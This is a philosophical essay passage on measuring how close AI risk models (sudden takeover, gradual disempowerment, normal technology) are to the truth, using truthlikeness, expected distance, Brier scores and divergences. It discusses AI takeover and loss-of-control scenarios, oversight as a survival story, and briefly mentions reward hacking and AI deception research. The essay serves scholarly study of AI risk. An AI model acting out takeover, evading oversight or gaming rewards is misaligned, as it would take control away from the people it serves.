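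For example, a government might need two years to pass a law giving it emergency powers over AI developers. If it wrongly believes that capability will rise gradually, it will act too late, so it has good reason to give S a weight of 3. Another government might already have the powers and give S a weight of 0.5. If both give the other traits a weight of 1, sudden takeover is furthest from the supposed truth for the first government, at 3, and closest for the second, at 0.5. Both rankings can be right, because the governments are asking different questions.

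A purpose also gives us a reason to reject C*. To decide whether emergency powers are worth having, a government needs to know how fast capability will rise and whether people will lose control. Knowing only that the two answers match would not help it much.

But a purpose doesn't always give each trait a fixed weight. A mistake about speed could do great harm if people are about to lose control, and almost none if they will keep control whatever happens. The harm from one mistake then depends on the truth about another trait, so we can't just add the mistakes up. To compare the models properly, the government would have to estimate how badly things would go if it acted on each model in each of the eight possible futures, which is much more work than counting wrong answers.

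Relying on purposes also gives up Popper's aim of saying that one theory is closer to the truth than another, whatever people plan to do with them. And advocates can choose whichever purpose favours their own model. Still, this seems the most useful reply for comparing risk models, because people usually consult them to decide what to do.

### What counts as losing control?

People who defend different AI risk models use the same words for different things. This can change the ranking as much as a trait like C* can, though nobody in the debate uses such a trait.

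"Control" is an example. The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as automatic shut-offs, mostly concern whether people can restrict or stop an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with whether people still influence the economy, culture and the state. In their milder scenario, "relative disempowerment", people could have working off switches throughout.

Suppose that this is how things turn out. Capability rises gradually, AI systems act on some unintended goals, and people can still switch any system off, but they have permanently lost their influence over institutions. Assume also that gradual disempowerment leaves people with the off switch, while sudden takeover takes away both the switch and the influence, and normal technology takes away neither. The distances then depend on what we mean by losing control:

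| Losing control means losing | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The off switch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Influence over institutions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either one, as two separate traits | 2 | 1 | 2 |

So sudden takeover can be joint closest to the truth or furthest from it in the same future. Treating the two meanings as separate traits looks like the fairest solution, but then we count four traits instead of three, and two of them are about control. The result also depends on how we read Kulveit and colleagues. If their model implies that people lose the off switch too, all three models are at distance 2 on the last row.

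People also use "alignment" in several ways. For Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI system's preferences have to be "aligned with our own", meaning that the system wants what people want. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a system is misaligned if it acts against its makers' intent. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether society as a whole serves human interests. If AI systems did exactly what their owners asked and most people lost their influence as a result, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that there was no misalignment, while Kulveit and colleagues could say that society had become badly misaligned.

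The word "intended" causes a similar problem for G. The simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles did what the reward encouraged but not what the researchers wanted. Whether it acquired an unintended goal depends on whether we compare its behaviour with their instructions or their wishes.

We also have to decide what counts as an agent, meaning something that pursues goals. In the three-trait table, gradual disempowerment has "no" under G because no individual AI system needs to pursue a goal that its makers didn't intend. But suppose AI systems run nearly all of a large company, and the company keeps expanding in ways that none of its founders or shareholders wanted. If we count the company as a single AI system with its own goal, we could change the answer under G to "yes". Gradual disempowerment would then be at distance 0 from the supposed truth, even though nobody had changed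 their prediction about what would happen.

### Could the disputants agree on the traits first?

They could probably agree on many of them if they replaced the disputed words with specific questions. They don't need a shared definition of "control" to agree on how to check whether a government can shut down any AI system within a day, or whether wages have fallen below 10% of output. Kulveit and colleagues already propose measures of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been trying to agree on similar indicators with the AI Futures Project.

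It would be harder to agree on which questions to include and how much each should count. A list with ten questions about wages and culture and one about off switches would give most of the weight to the kind of control that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. Someone could just as easily write a list weighted the other way, and neither list would contain a false or meaningless trait.

The best time to choose the vocabulary and weights is before anyone knows the outcome. A description that matches the truth completely is at distance 0 whatever the vocabulary and weights, so someone who was certain of a complete model would have no reason to prefer one list of traits to another. People who are less certain could choose traits that would make their likely mistakes look small, but before the outcome they have to guess which mistakes those will be.

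## Can closeness to the truth be estimated before the truth is known?

So far we have measured every distance from a truth that we assumed. People who disagree about AI have no such truth to measure from, and critics of truthlikeness have turned this problem into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If we can find out the truth about a question, we can believe it and don't need theories that are merely close to it. If we can't, we also have no way to find out how close any theory is. The philosopher Larry Laudan called talk of closeness to the truth "so much mumbo jumbo". Niiniluoto quotes this remark in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress* but disagrees with it.

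Learning part of the truth can take us further from the whole truth, so we can't assume that each truth we learn brings us closer. Suppose again that capability rises gradually, AI systems act on unintended goals and people permanently lose control. Someone has narrowed the future down to two possibilities. The first is gradual disempowerment, which gets one of these three things wrong. The second is that capability rises abruptly, AI systems act on unintended goals and people keep control, which gets two wrong. The average distance of this belief from the truth is 1.5. The person then learns, correctly, that AI systems act on unintended goals. This rules out gradual disempowerment and leaves only the less accurate possibility, so the distance rises to 2.

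### Averaging over the possible truths

Niiniluoto's better answer, proposed in 1977, is to estimate closeness to the truth the way we estimate other things we can't observe. Nobody can see a coin's chance of landing heads, and almost any chance is compatible with any sequence of tosses. But if we start by treating every value as equally likely and then see 70 heads in 100 tosses, our best estimate of the chance is 71/102, or about 0.70. This is the average of the possible values, weighted by how probable each one is given the tosses.

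To estimate the truthlikeness of a claim A on evidence e, we do the same with possible truths:

ETL(A | e) = Σ TL(A | Wᵢ) × P(Wᵢ | e)

- Wᵢ is one complete description of how things might be. With three yes-or-no traits there are eight.
- TL(A | Wᵢ) is how close A would be to the truth if Wᵢ were the truth. We can calculate this without knowing what the truth is, once we have chosen a measure.
- P(Wᵢ | e) is the probability of Wᵢ on the evidence.
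- Σ means that we add up the results for all the possible truths.

The total, ETL, is the expected truthlikeness of A. If we use distances instead of truthlikeness, the formula gives an expected distance, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a sceptic gives a probability of 0.3 to an abrupt rise in capability (S), 0.5 to AI systems acting on unintended goals (G) and 0.2 to people permanently losing control (C). If the traits are independent, we can multiply these to get the probability of each possible truth. The last three columns give each model's distance from that truth.

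| Possible truth (S, G, C) | Probability | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 0.28 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 0.07 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 0.28 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 0.12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 0.12 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
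| **Expected distance** | | **2.0** | **1.6** | **1.0** |

There is a much quicker way to get the bottom row. The distance of a complete model is the number of mistakes it makes, so its expected distance is its expected number of mistakes. On any one trait it makes either one mistake or none, and the expected number is then just the probability that it is wrong:

expected distance = P(wrong about S) + P(wrong about G) + P(wrong about C)

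Under the sudden takeover model, the answer to all three questions is yes, so its score is 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.0. Gradual disempowerment scores 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.6, and normal technology scores 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0.

The shortcut works even if the traits are not independent, because the average total of the mistakes is the sum of their individual averages, whether or not they tend to occur together. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the traits come in bundles. Once we have a probability for each trait, the bundling doesn't affect the scores, though it does affect how they change with new evidence.

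### Opposite priors give opposite rankings

A believer in AI catastrophe might give S, G and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The scores would then be 1.0 for sudden takeover, 1.6 for gradual disempowerment and 2.0 for normal technology, which reverses the sceptic's ranking. The reversal comes entirely from the probabilities, since the models, the traits and the measure of distance are the same in both cases.

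If the two people average their probabilities, sudden takeover and normal technology tie at 1.5. Gradual disempowerment, which both people ranked in the middle, stays at 1.6 and now comes last.

We can see where the disagreement comes from by comparing the models in pairs:

- Gradual disempowerment beats normal technology if P(C) is more than 1/2.
- Sudden takeover beats gradual disempowerment if P(S) + P(G) is more than 1.
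- Sudden takeover beats normal technology if P(S) + P(G) + P(C) is more than 1.5.

Gradual disempowerment and normal technology differ only about C, so their ranking depends only on whether people are more likely than not to lose control. Their defenders disagree about exactly this. Comparing the two models this way therefore requires first estimating the chance of catastrophe.

Niiniluoto answers the complaint that such estimates aren't objective by distinguishing real progress from estimated progress. Real progress happens when a new theory is closer to the truth than the old one, whatever anyone believes. Estimated progress happens when the new theory has a higher expected truthlikeness, which does depend on beliefs. But so does any judgement about which theories are true, and he sees no reason to expect judgements of closeness to be more certain. This seems right as a defence of the concept,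 but it is less helpful to the sceptic and the believer, who could have seen all the same evidence and still be at 0.2 and 0.7.

### Expected truthlikeness is not probability

Although the ranking of two models sometimes comes down to a single probability, one reason not to use probabilities throughout is that detailed models are almost certainly false somewhere. Expected truthlikeness can still compare them. Niiniluoto points out in *Successful science without miracles* that it can be high even for a theory whose probability is zero. For example, we know there aren't 7 planets, but 7 is only one away from the right number.

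This can happen when we don't know the truth, too. Suppose we knew that exactly two of the three traits were true, and each of the three pairs was equally likely. Sudden takeover includes all three traits, so it would certainly be false, but it would be wrong about only one trait, which makes its expected distance 1. The three models that could still be true would each have an expected distance of 4/3, because each has a one-in-three chance of being exactly right and a two-in-three chance of being wrong about two traits. Someone who wants to avoid large errors would probably choose sudden takeover, but someone who wants a chance of being exactly right would not.

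Probability and expected truthlikeness also treat added detail differently, which may lead people to confuse them. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the longer description, though it can't be more probable than the shorter one.

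*The whole truth about Linda*, by Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, argues that "feminist bank teller" may well have higher expected truthlikeness than "bank teller" as a description of Linda. Their measure rewards a claim for each right answer and penalizes it for each wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are equal, adding an answer raises the expected score whenever that answer is more likely right than wrong. Linda is probably a feminist, so adding "feminist" raises the expected score. Something similar may happen when people find a detailed story about AI more convincing than its conclusion alone.

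We can use the same rule to check whether a risk model does better than saying nothing. On the average measure, "anything may happen" always scores 1.5. Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment score worse than that under the sceptic's probabilities, while gradual disempowerment and normal technology score worse under the believer's.

Cevolani and colleagues also allow the penalty to be larger than the prize, for people who care more about avoiding errors than about finding truths. A larger penalty can't change the ranking of complete models, since they all answer the same number of questions, but it does affect how they compare with vaguer claims. If the penalty is twice the prize, an answer has to be more than 2/3 likely to raise the expected score. On the believer's probabilities, sudden takeover then has an expected score of 0, and the claim that people will permanently lose control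 scores slightly higher. The believer would do best to say nothing about how fast capability will rise, because 0.6 is below 2/3.

### What evidence can change

Suppose the sceptic reads some convincing research on deception by AI systems and raises the probability of G from 0.5 to 0.7, leaving S and C alone. The scores become:

| Risk model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 2.0 | 1.8 |
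| Gradual disempowerment | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Normal technology | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Sudden takeover now scores as well as gradual disempowerment but still much worse than normal technology. Even if the sceptic became certain of G, sudden takeover would only tie with normal technology, at 1.5 each. The gap between gradual disempowerment and normal technology stays at 0.6 whatever probability the sceptic gives G, because G is false in both models.

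The sceptic would probably also have to change the probability of C. If people have a 35% chance of losing control when AI systems act on unintended goals and a 5% chance otherwise, then raising G from 0.5 to 0.7 raises C from 0.2 to 0.26. The scores would be 1.74, 1.74 and 1.26. But to know how much to raise C, we must already have a view about how often unintended goals lead to catastrophe, and the research on deception may provide little evidence about that.

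Evidence is most useful when it settles a trait completely. Suppose we compare sudden takeover with a model that is identical except that AI systems become dangerous gradually. If we then see capability rise abruptly, sudden takeover is ahead by exactly one point. The sceptic and the believer have to agree about this, whatever they think about G and C, as long as they have agreed on the vocabulary.

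No two of the three published models differ only about S, but observing S would still help. Once everyone is certain that capability has risen abruptly, P(S) is 1, so P(S) + P(G) is more than 1 for anyone who gives G any chance. Practically everybody who counts the traits equally would then estimate that sudden takeover is closer to the truth than gradual disempowerment.

The comparison with normal technology gives a stranger result. With S at 1 and the sceptic's other probabilities unchanged, sudden takeover scores 1.3 and normal technology 1.7. The sceptic would have to say that sudden takeover is probably closer to the truth, while remaining 80% sure that people will keep control. This follows correctly from the formula, but it isn't what most people want to know when they ask which risk model is better. Giving C more weight could avoid this result, but it would also make the ranking depend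 more on the probability that the two people disagree about.

A gradual rise is also harder to observe than an abrupt one. Twenty years of steady progress would make S less probable, perhaps much less, but would not rule it out, because a jump could still come as long as progress continued.

### When does the estimate approach the real value?

We might hope that a claim's expected truthlikeness will eventually match its actual truthlikeness as we gather more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a setting, based on Jaakko Hintikka's 1965 system of inductive logic, in which this provably happens.

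In Hintikka's simplest framework, we describe things by a few yes-or-no properties, and each combination of answers is a kind of thing. Two properties give four kinds. A complete theory is a full list of the kinds that have at least one member. There are 15 such theories for four kinds, since each kind either exists or doesn't, and we leave out the theory that nothing exists.

Hintikka gave each complete theory the same starting probability. This avoided a problem with an earlier system by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which general claims like "all ravens are black" had a probability of zero in an infinite universe, and no finite amount of evidence could raise it.

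As we observe more things, the probabilities change as follows:

1. Whenever we see a new kind of thing, we can reject every theory on which that kind doesn't exist.
2. Among the theories that remain, the most probable is the one on which only the kinds we have already seen exist. If there were others, we would probably have come across them by now.
3. There are only finitely many kinds, so at some point we see a new one for the last time. After that, the probability of the theory that nothing else exists approaches 1.

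The expected truthlikeness of any claim therefore approaches the value it would have if that theory were true. But the theory is true only if we eventually see at least one example of every kind that exists. If we never see one of the kinds, we become more and more confident in a false theory, and our estimates approach the wrong values.

Suppose, for example, that there are just two kinds of AI system, controllable and uncontrollable, so there are three theories: only controllable systems ever exist, only uncontrollable ones do, or both do. Each starts with a probability of 1/3. If both kinds exist, assume that every mixture of the two is equally likely at first. Now suppose the first 98 systems we examine are all controllable. This result was certain if only controllable systems exist, and had a probability of 1/99 if both kinds exist. So the probability that only controllable systems ever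 exist rises to 99%.

The calculation treats all AI systems as members of a single population. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only systems much smarter than people are dangerous, none of the 98 systems observed could have been uncontrollable, and observing another thousand like them would not help. The evidence would cover every kind of system only after someone built a superhuman one, which might be too late. Barnett and colleagues can be more optimistic about getting this evidence earlier, because they expect partial failures along the way that would provide examples of the missing kind.

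There are two other reasons not to rely on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have worked it out in detail only for languages that describe the properties of individual things, not the relations between them. The result also applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long the estimates can stay bad. People can permanently lose control only once, so we can't collect a large sample of outcomes.

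### Survival stories

If evidence can't bring people's probabilities together in time, the ranking depends heavily on where those probabilities come from. One of the more careful attempts to derive them is by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years and find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
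- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

They think each story faces a serious challenge. AI capabilities have been improving quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind them. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country and company would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. For example, a hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about an 86% chance of disaster over 2,000 years.

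Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. So to estimate P(doom), the probability that this happens, they multiply four numbers: the chance that the technical plateau fails, the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has, and so on. They do this for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
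| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

The first four columns of numbers show each story's chance of success if the earlier stories have failed. At each step, the pessimist's probability of failure is 9 times the strong optimist's, so over four steps it is 9^4, or 6,561, times as high.

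Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us, then keeping the total risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. This is a useful argument against people who consider the risk negligible, but it is much less useful for ranking the risk models. If we used these figures as the probability of C, normal technology would rank above gradual disempowerment for everyone in the table except the pessimist.

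But P(doom) isn't quite the probability of C. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of doom covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political power but mostly leave people free to run their own lives, which Kulveit and colleagues would surely call a loss of control. The cultural plateau fan's P(doom) is only about two percentage points below 50%, so giving this milder outcome a 3% chance would put gradual disempowerment ahead.

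### Objections to the arithmetic

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but argues that it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. People might well use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but such methods would work only if the overseeing systems were aligned, so they fail if alignment fails. Someone who initially gave every story a 50% chance, and who thinks half of the promising oversight methods are of this sort, should cut oversight's chance to 25%. P(doom) then rises from 6.25% to 9.375%, an increase of half (Grossi describes it as roughly a third).

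Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance that oversight works *given* that alignment has failed, so a careful person would already have allowed for this. But the condition is easy to forget when every box contains the same round number.

Grossi also questions whether there are only four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a category for any others. If we give this category a 50% chance, P(doom) halves to about 3.1%. If we later find that it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) is only about 0.4%. So P(doom) depends on how finely we divide up the stories we haven't thought of. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving this category a probability, or even a range, and so none for P(doom) either. To show how hard it is to foresee what a technology will do, he mentions that Bell Laboratories at first refused to apply for a patent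 on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

The three-trait example has the same problem, even though "yes" and "no" under C cover every possible future, including the ones nobody has imagined. The probability we give to "yes" has to include all the unimagined ways of losing control, and the probability we give to "no" has to include all the unimagined ways of keeping it. Dividing the unimagined futures between two answers doesn't make their probability easier to estimate.

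Grossi also objects that our estimate of the risk can change the risk. After accidents like Chernobyl, funding for nuclear research dried up, and he suggests that this may have delayed safer reactors. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people worse at overseeing the systems that somebody builds anyway. An estimate could also lower the risk. If enough people found the sudden takeover model convincing, they might refuse to build superhuman AI, and would then keep control partly because they had believed a model in which they lose it. The probability of C therefore depends on which risk models people accept, and we can't estimate it without taking that into account.

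### Are these probabilities about anything?

The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that P(doom) figures describe only the speaker's state of mind. It reports estimates of roughly 95–100% from Yudkowsky, 10–20% from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen, with an average of about 14% among AI researchers surveyed. If cardiologists with the same scans disagreed this much about one patient, we would doubt their expertise.

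The essay contrasts these figures with an estimate that John Graunt, a London merchant, made from parish records in 1662. He estimated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown that he was wrong. The outcome can't show that a P(doom) of 30% is wrong, because that estimate allows for both a good outcome and a bad one.

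Weather forecasts have the same problem, since a single day's weather can't refute a 30% chance of rain. We trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 30% of the days for which they say 30%. The essay acknowledges this but says that P(doom) has no such record. Some people are very good at forecasting elections and ceasefires, but those questions resolve quickly and resemble earlier ones, so that skill may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The essay also finds no principled way to choose which past events to compare it with.

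The Cosmos Institute recommends that researchers make and test narrower claims, for instance that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour. It also points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed figure for the chance of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the need to judge probabilities. A government with a limited budget still has to decide which harms to watch for, and it would be odd to ignore how likely they are.

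The essay's criticism applies much more to some comparisons of the three risk models than to others. Narrower claims of the sort it recommends could change the probabilities of S and G, which affect how sudden takeover compares with the other two models. The comparison between gradual disempowerment and normal technology depends only on C, the trait for which we have nothing like Graunt's records.

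### Using ranges instead of single numbers

The essay says that Bayesian reasoning requires precise probabilities, but some philosophers and statisticians think that someone with little evidence should hold a range of probabilities, which they call an imprecise credence. A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and a person who has never seen it might both say 50%, but the second has much less reason to. The second person could show this by saying "somewhere between 20% and 80%" instead. The essay mentions the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where we can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where we can't. Ranges are one way to keep that distinction while still using probabilities.

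If we use ranges, the natural rule is to rank one model above another only if it has the lower expected distance on every combination of probabilities that we allow. Suppose someone can't choose between the sceptic and the believer, and so allows 0.3 to 0.6 for S, 0.5 to 0.7 for G and 0.2 to 0.7 for C. Then:

- P(C) may be above or below 1/2, so gradual disempowerment and normal technology are unranked.
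- P(S) + P(G) may be anything from 0.8 to 1.3, so sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment are unranked.
- P(S) + P(G) + P(C) may be anything from 1.0 to 2.0, so sudden takeover and normal technology are unranked.

This person can't say that any of the three models is closer to the truth than another, but that doesn't mean they are equally close. If they were tied, a small piece of evidence in favour of one would be enough to rank it above the others. Here, the person usually still can't rank them after seeing such evidence.

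Wide ranges don't always prevent a ranking. If someone had no idea about S and G but was sure that C was between 0.1 and 0.4, the expected distance of normal technology could be anything from 0.1 to 2.4, and that of gradual disempowerment anything from 0.6 to 2.9. These ranges overlap a lot, but normal technology's expected distance would still be lower by at least 0.2 whichever probabilities turned out to be reasonable, because any change in S or G changes both expected distances by the same amount.

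Cappelen and colleagues also apply their method to ranges, using the example of a hesitant pessimist who gives each survival story a 5% to 25% chance. They calculate a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%, though the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75^4 is 0.316. Both ranges include 50%, so if we again used P(doom) for C, even this pessimist could not rank gradual disempowerment above normal technology.

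We can also work out how much evidence would settle the matter. If someone's range for C is 0.2 to 0.7, the whole range moves above one half only after evidence that is more than four times as likely if people are going to lose control as it is if they aren't. Moving the whole range below one half takes evidence that is more than 7/3 times as likely if people are going to keep control as it is if they are going to lose it. Both thresholds are fairly low by the standards of ordinary science. But if two models predict the same things until it is too late, any evidence we get before then has a ratio of 1.

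Grossi's argument about unknown survival stories would lead to the widest range, from 0 to 1. Someone who starts with that range can't learn anything about C from evidence that merely makes it more or less likely. However strong the evidence is, some starting probabilities in the range are close enough to 0 or 1 to cancel it out, so the range afterwards still runs from 0 to 1. To rank gradual disempowerment and normal technology at all before the outcome is known, a person has to rule out some probabilities of losing control as unreasonable in advance.

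## Do measures made for probabilistic models do better?

Most people who defend a risk model give catastrophe a probability instead of answering yes or no. Statisticians judge probabilities with scoring rules, which grade a stated probability once we know the outcome, and divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. Either might seem a better measure of closeness to the truth than counting mistakes.

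### What the Brier score misses

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score. For each possible answer, we take the difference between its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and the probability someone gave it, then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (truth value − probability)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 70% chance that people permanently lose control and a 30% chance that they don't scores 0.18 if they do and 0.98 if they don't.

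When the differences are squared, people expect the lowest penalty if they state the probabilities they really hold. Suppose you think that losing control has a probability of 0.6. Your expected penalty on that answer is 0.24 if you say 0.6, and 0.4 if you say 1. With plain differences, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.4, so you would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score "proper" if it rewards stating your real probabilities in this way.

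In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy to defend the laws of probability. Someone who gives 60% to losing control and 60% to keeping it breaks those laws, and has a Brier score of 0.52 whatever happens. Changing both figures to 50% lowers the score to 0.50 in either case. Joyce proved that, for measures of accuracy that meet certain conditions, anyone who breaks the laws could be more accurate in every possible case by obeying them. The conditions matter because adding plain differences instead of squared ones would give both pairs of figures a score of 1.

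None of this makes the score sensitive to similarity. There are 8 planets, and someone who is certain that there are 9 has a Brier score of 2, because they gave 0 to the true answer and 1 to a false one. Someone who is certain that there are 9 billion also scores 2. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, gives a less extreme case. Bob is 30, and two people guess his age:

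| Age | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both score 0.46, although the first person put more probability on ages close to 30.

A defender of the score can reply that we asked too few questions. If we also ask whether there are more than 8 planets, more than 9 and so on, the person who said 9 gets one wrong and the person who said 9 billion gets nearly 9 billion wrong. If we ask whether Bob is at most 28, at most 29 and so on, the first person scores 0.20 and the second 0.26.

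The same method works for the three traits. Suppose again that capability rises gradually, AI systems act on unintended goals and people permanently lose control. If we treat the eight combinations as unrelated answers, certainty in sudden takeover and certainty in normal technology both score 2. If we score the "yes" on each trait separately, they score 1 and 2, which are their distances from the truth. But this brings back the problem of vocabulary, because we have to decide which questions to ask.

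### Can a proper score respect closeness?

In the same example, sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment are each wrong about one trait. If one person is certain of sudden takeover and another gives each model a 50% chance, scoring trait by trait gives the first person 1. The second person gives 50% to S, 50% to G and 100% to C, and so gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5. Lower is better, so the score favours the second person, even though both models that person considers possible are as far from the truth as the first person's.

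Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019), argues that this problem is unavoidable. He defends a principle called proximity, which implies that dividing your belief between two equally distant errors can't make you more accurate than being certain of one of them. The usual proper scores conflict with it because they penalize being half wrong less than half as much as being completely wrong. The person with divided belief therefore scores better unless the score gives no weight to the questions on which the two errors differ, but it needs some of those questions to distinguish near misses from distant ones. Scoring by plain differences would satisfy proximity here, since both people would score 1, but it rewards exaggeration.

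Proximity is less convincing for degrees of belief than for flat claims. The divided person gave the right answers about speed and goals a 50% chance, so they would have had some reason to prepare for what happened. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield argues that a proper score can value closeness to the truth. According to *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, she replaces proximity with a weaker requirement, roughly that putting more probability on possibilities similar to the truth should improve accuracy, other things being equal. The extra questions about Bob's age show how a proper score can reward this.

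Mărginean changes the Brier score in two ways. He scores only answers that exclude one another, and he chooses the weights after the truth is known. Suppose weather is either hot or cold and either rainy or dry, and it turns out to be hot and rainy. Mărginean would give no weight to the two near misses (hot and dry, cold and rainy) and some weight to the truth and its opposite (cold and dry). Certainty in a near miss then gets a smaller penalty than certainty in the opposite. He also says that certainty in one near miss will score better than dividing belief between both, but with these weights they score the same.

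More seriously, the score stops being proper. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/3 each to hot and rainy, hot and dry, and cold and dry. If the truth and its opposite each get a weight of 1/2, an honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.259, but reporting 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 lowers it to 0.25. Exaggerating the probability of hot and dry helps because it differs from each of the other two possibilities in only one respect.

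Mărginean wants flexible weights because he thinks no single formula captures every kind of similarity. If a house contains 90 legs and everyone in it has two, a guess of 94 seems closer than a guess of 91, which would require an extra person with only one leg. This is a good example of why we need background knowledge, but it doesn't show why we should wait for the answer. If we wait until we know the truth about a risk model, we can't use the score when we need it.

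### The nearest false model

Another approach compares each model with the process that produces the data. If that process gives an observation x the probability q(x), and a model gives it p(x), the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) ÷ p(x))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. It is not quite a distance, because swapping q and p usually changes the result.

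Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One model gives heads a probability of 50% and another gives it 80%. Both are false, with divergences from the truth of about 0.020 and 0.105. The difference, about 0.0845, is how quickly evidence builds up per toss for the better model. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the likelihood ratio is e^(0.0845 × 100), or about 4,700 to 1 in favour of the first model.

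More generally, if the data keep coming from a stable process and no model starts with a probability of zero, then under fairly mild conditions Bayesian updating concentrates probability on whichever model has the smallest divergence, even if every model is false. This seems to give us a way to find the model closest to the truth by collecting evidence.

But "closest" here means closest in its predictions about the data we collect. If two risk models assign the same probabilities to every observation made before the outcome, their divergences from the truth on those observations are equal, so the observations provide no evidence for one model over the other.

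The model closest to the data can still be wrong about the outcome. Suppose AI systems misbehave in 30% of 1,000 tests. One version of the normal technology model predicted 30%, and the sudden takeover model predicted 40%. The results move the odds by a factor of about 2.4 billion toward normal technology. This is overwhelming evidence against the 40% figure, but a defender of sudden takeover could change it to 30% and keep the claim about losing control. Critics could fairly object that the defender made this change after seeing the results. It would still be a mistake to treat 2.4 billion to 1 as the odds that people will keep control.

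### Giving a probability to a model we know is false

In the coin example, we also give a probability of more than 99.9% to a model that we know is false, but the usual laws of probability require us to give any such model a probability of zero.

Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that scientists break this rule all the time. For instance, they estimate the wind speed of tropical storms from air pressure with a simple formula that rests on physically impossible assumptions. Linguists describe language families as trees, as if each language split instantly and the resulting languages never influenced each other again. If these scientists gave every false hypothesis a probability of zero, they would have no hypotheses left to compare.

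We might try giving the probability to a different claim, that a certain hypothesis is the best one available. Vassend objects that this claim makes no predictions. "The coin lands heads 30% of the time" tells us how likely each sequence of tosses is, but "30% is the best available estimate" doesn't, so we can't update on the tosses in the usual way. He proposes reinterpreting the probability itself, and discusses two ways to do it:

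- It is the probability that the hypothesis is closest to the truth among those we are considering.
- It is the probability the hypothesis would have if one of those we are considering were true. The philosopher Jan Sprenger proposed this reading.

Vassend argues that we can translate each reading into the other. Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), calls this argument basically correct but says its technical details need correcting.

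The simplest versions of the two readings can give different results for risk models. One example is the sceptic who gives S, G and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For the first reading, we assign the probability of each of the eight possible truths to whichever of the three published models is closest to it, splitting it evenly if two tie. For the second, we compare the probabilities that each model is exactly right, scaled to add up to 1.

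| Risk model | Expected distance | Probability of being closest | Probability if one of the three is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Normal technology | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

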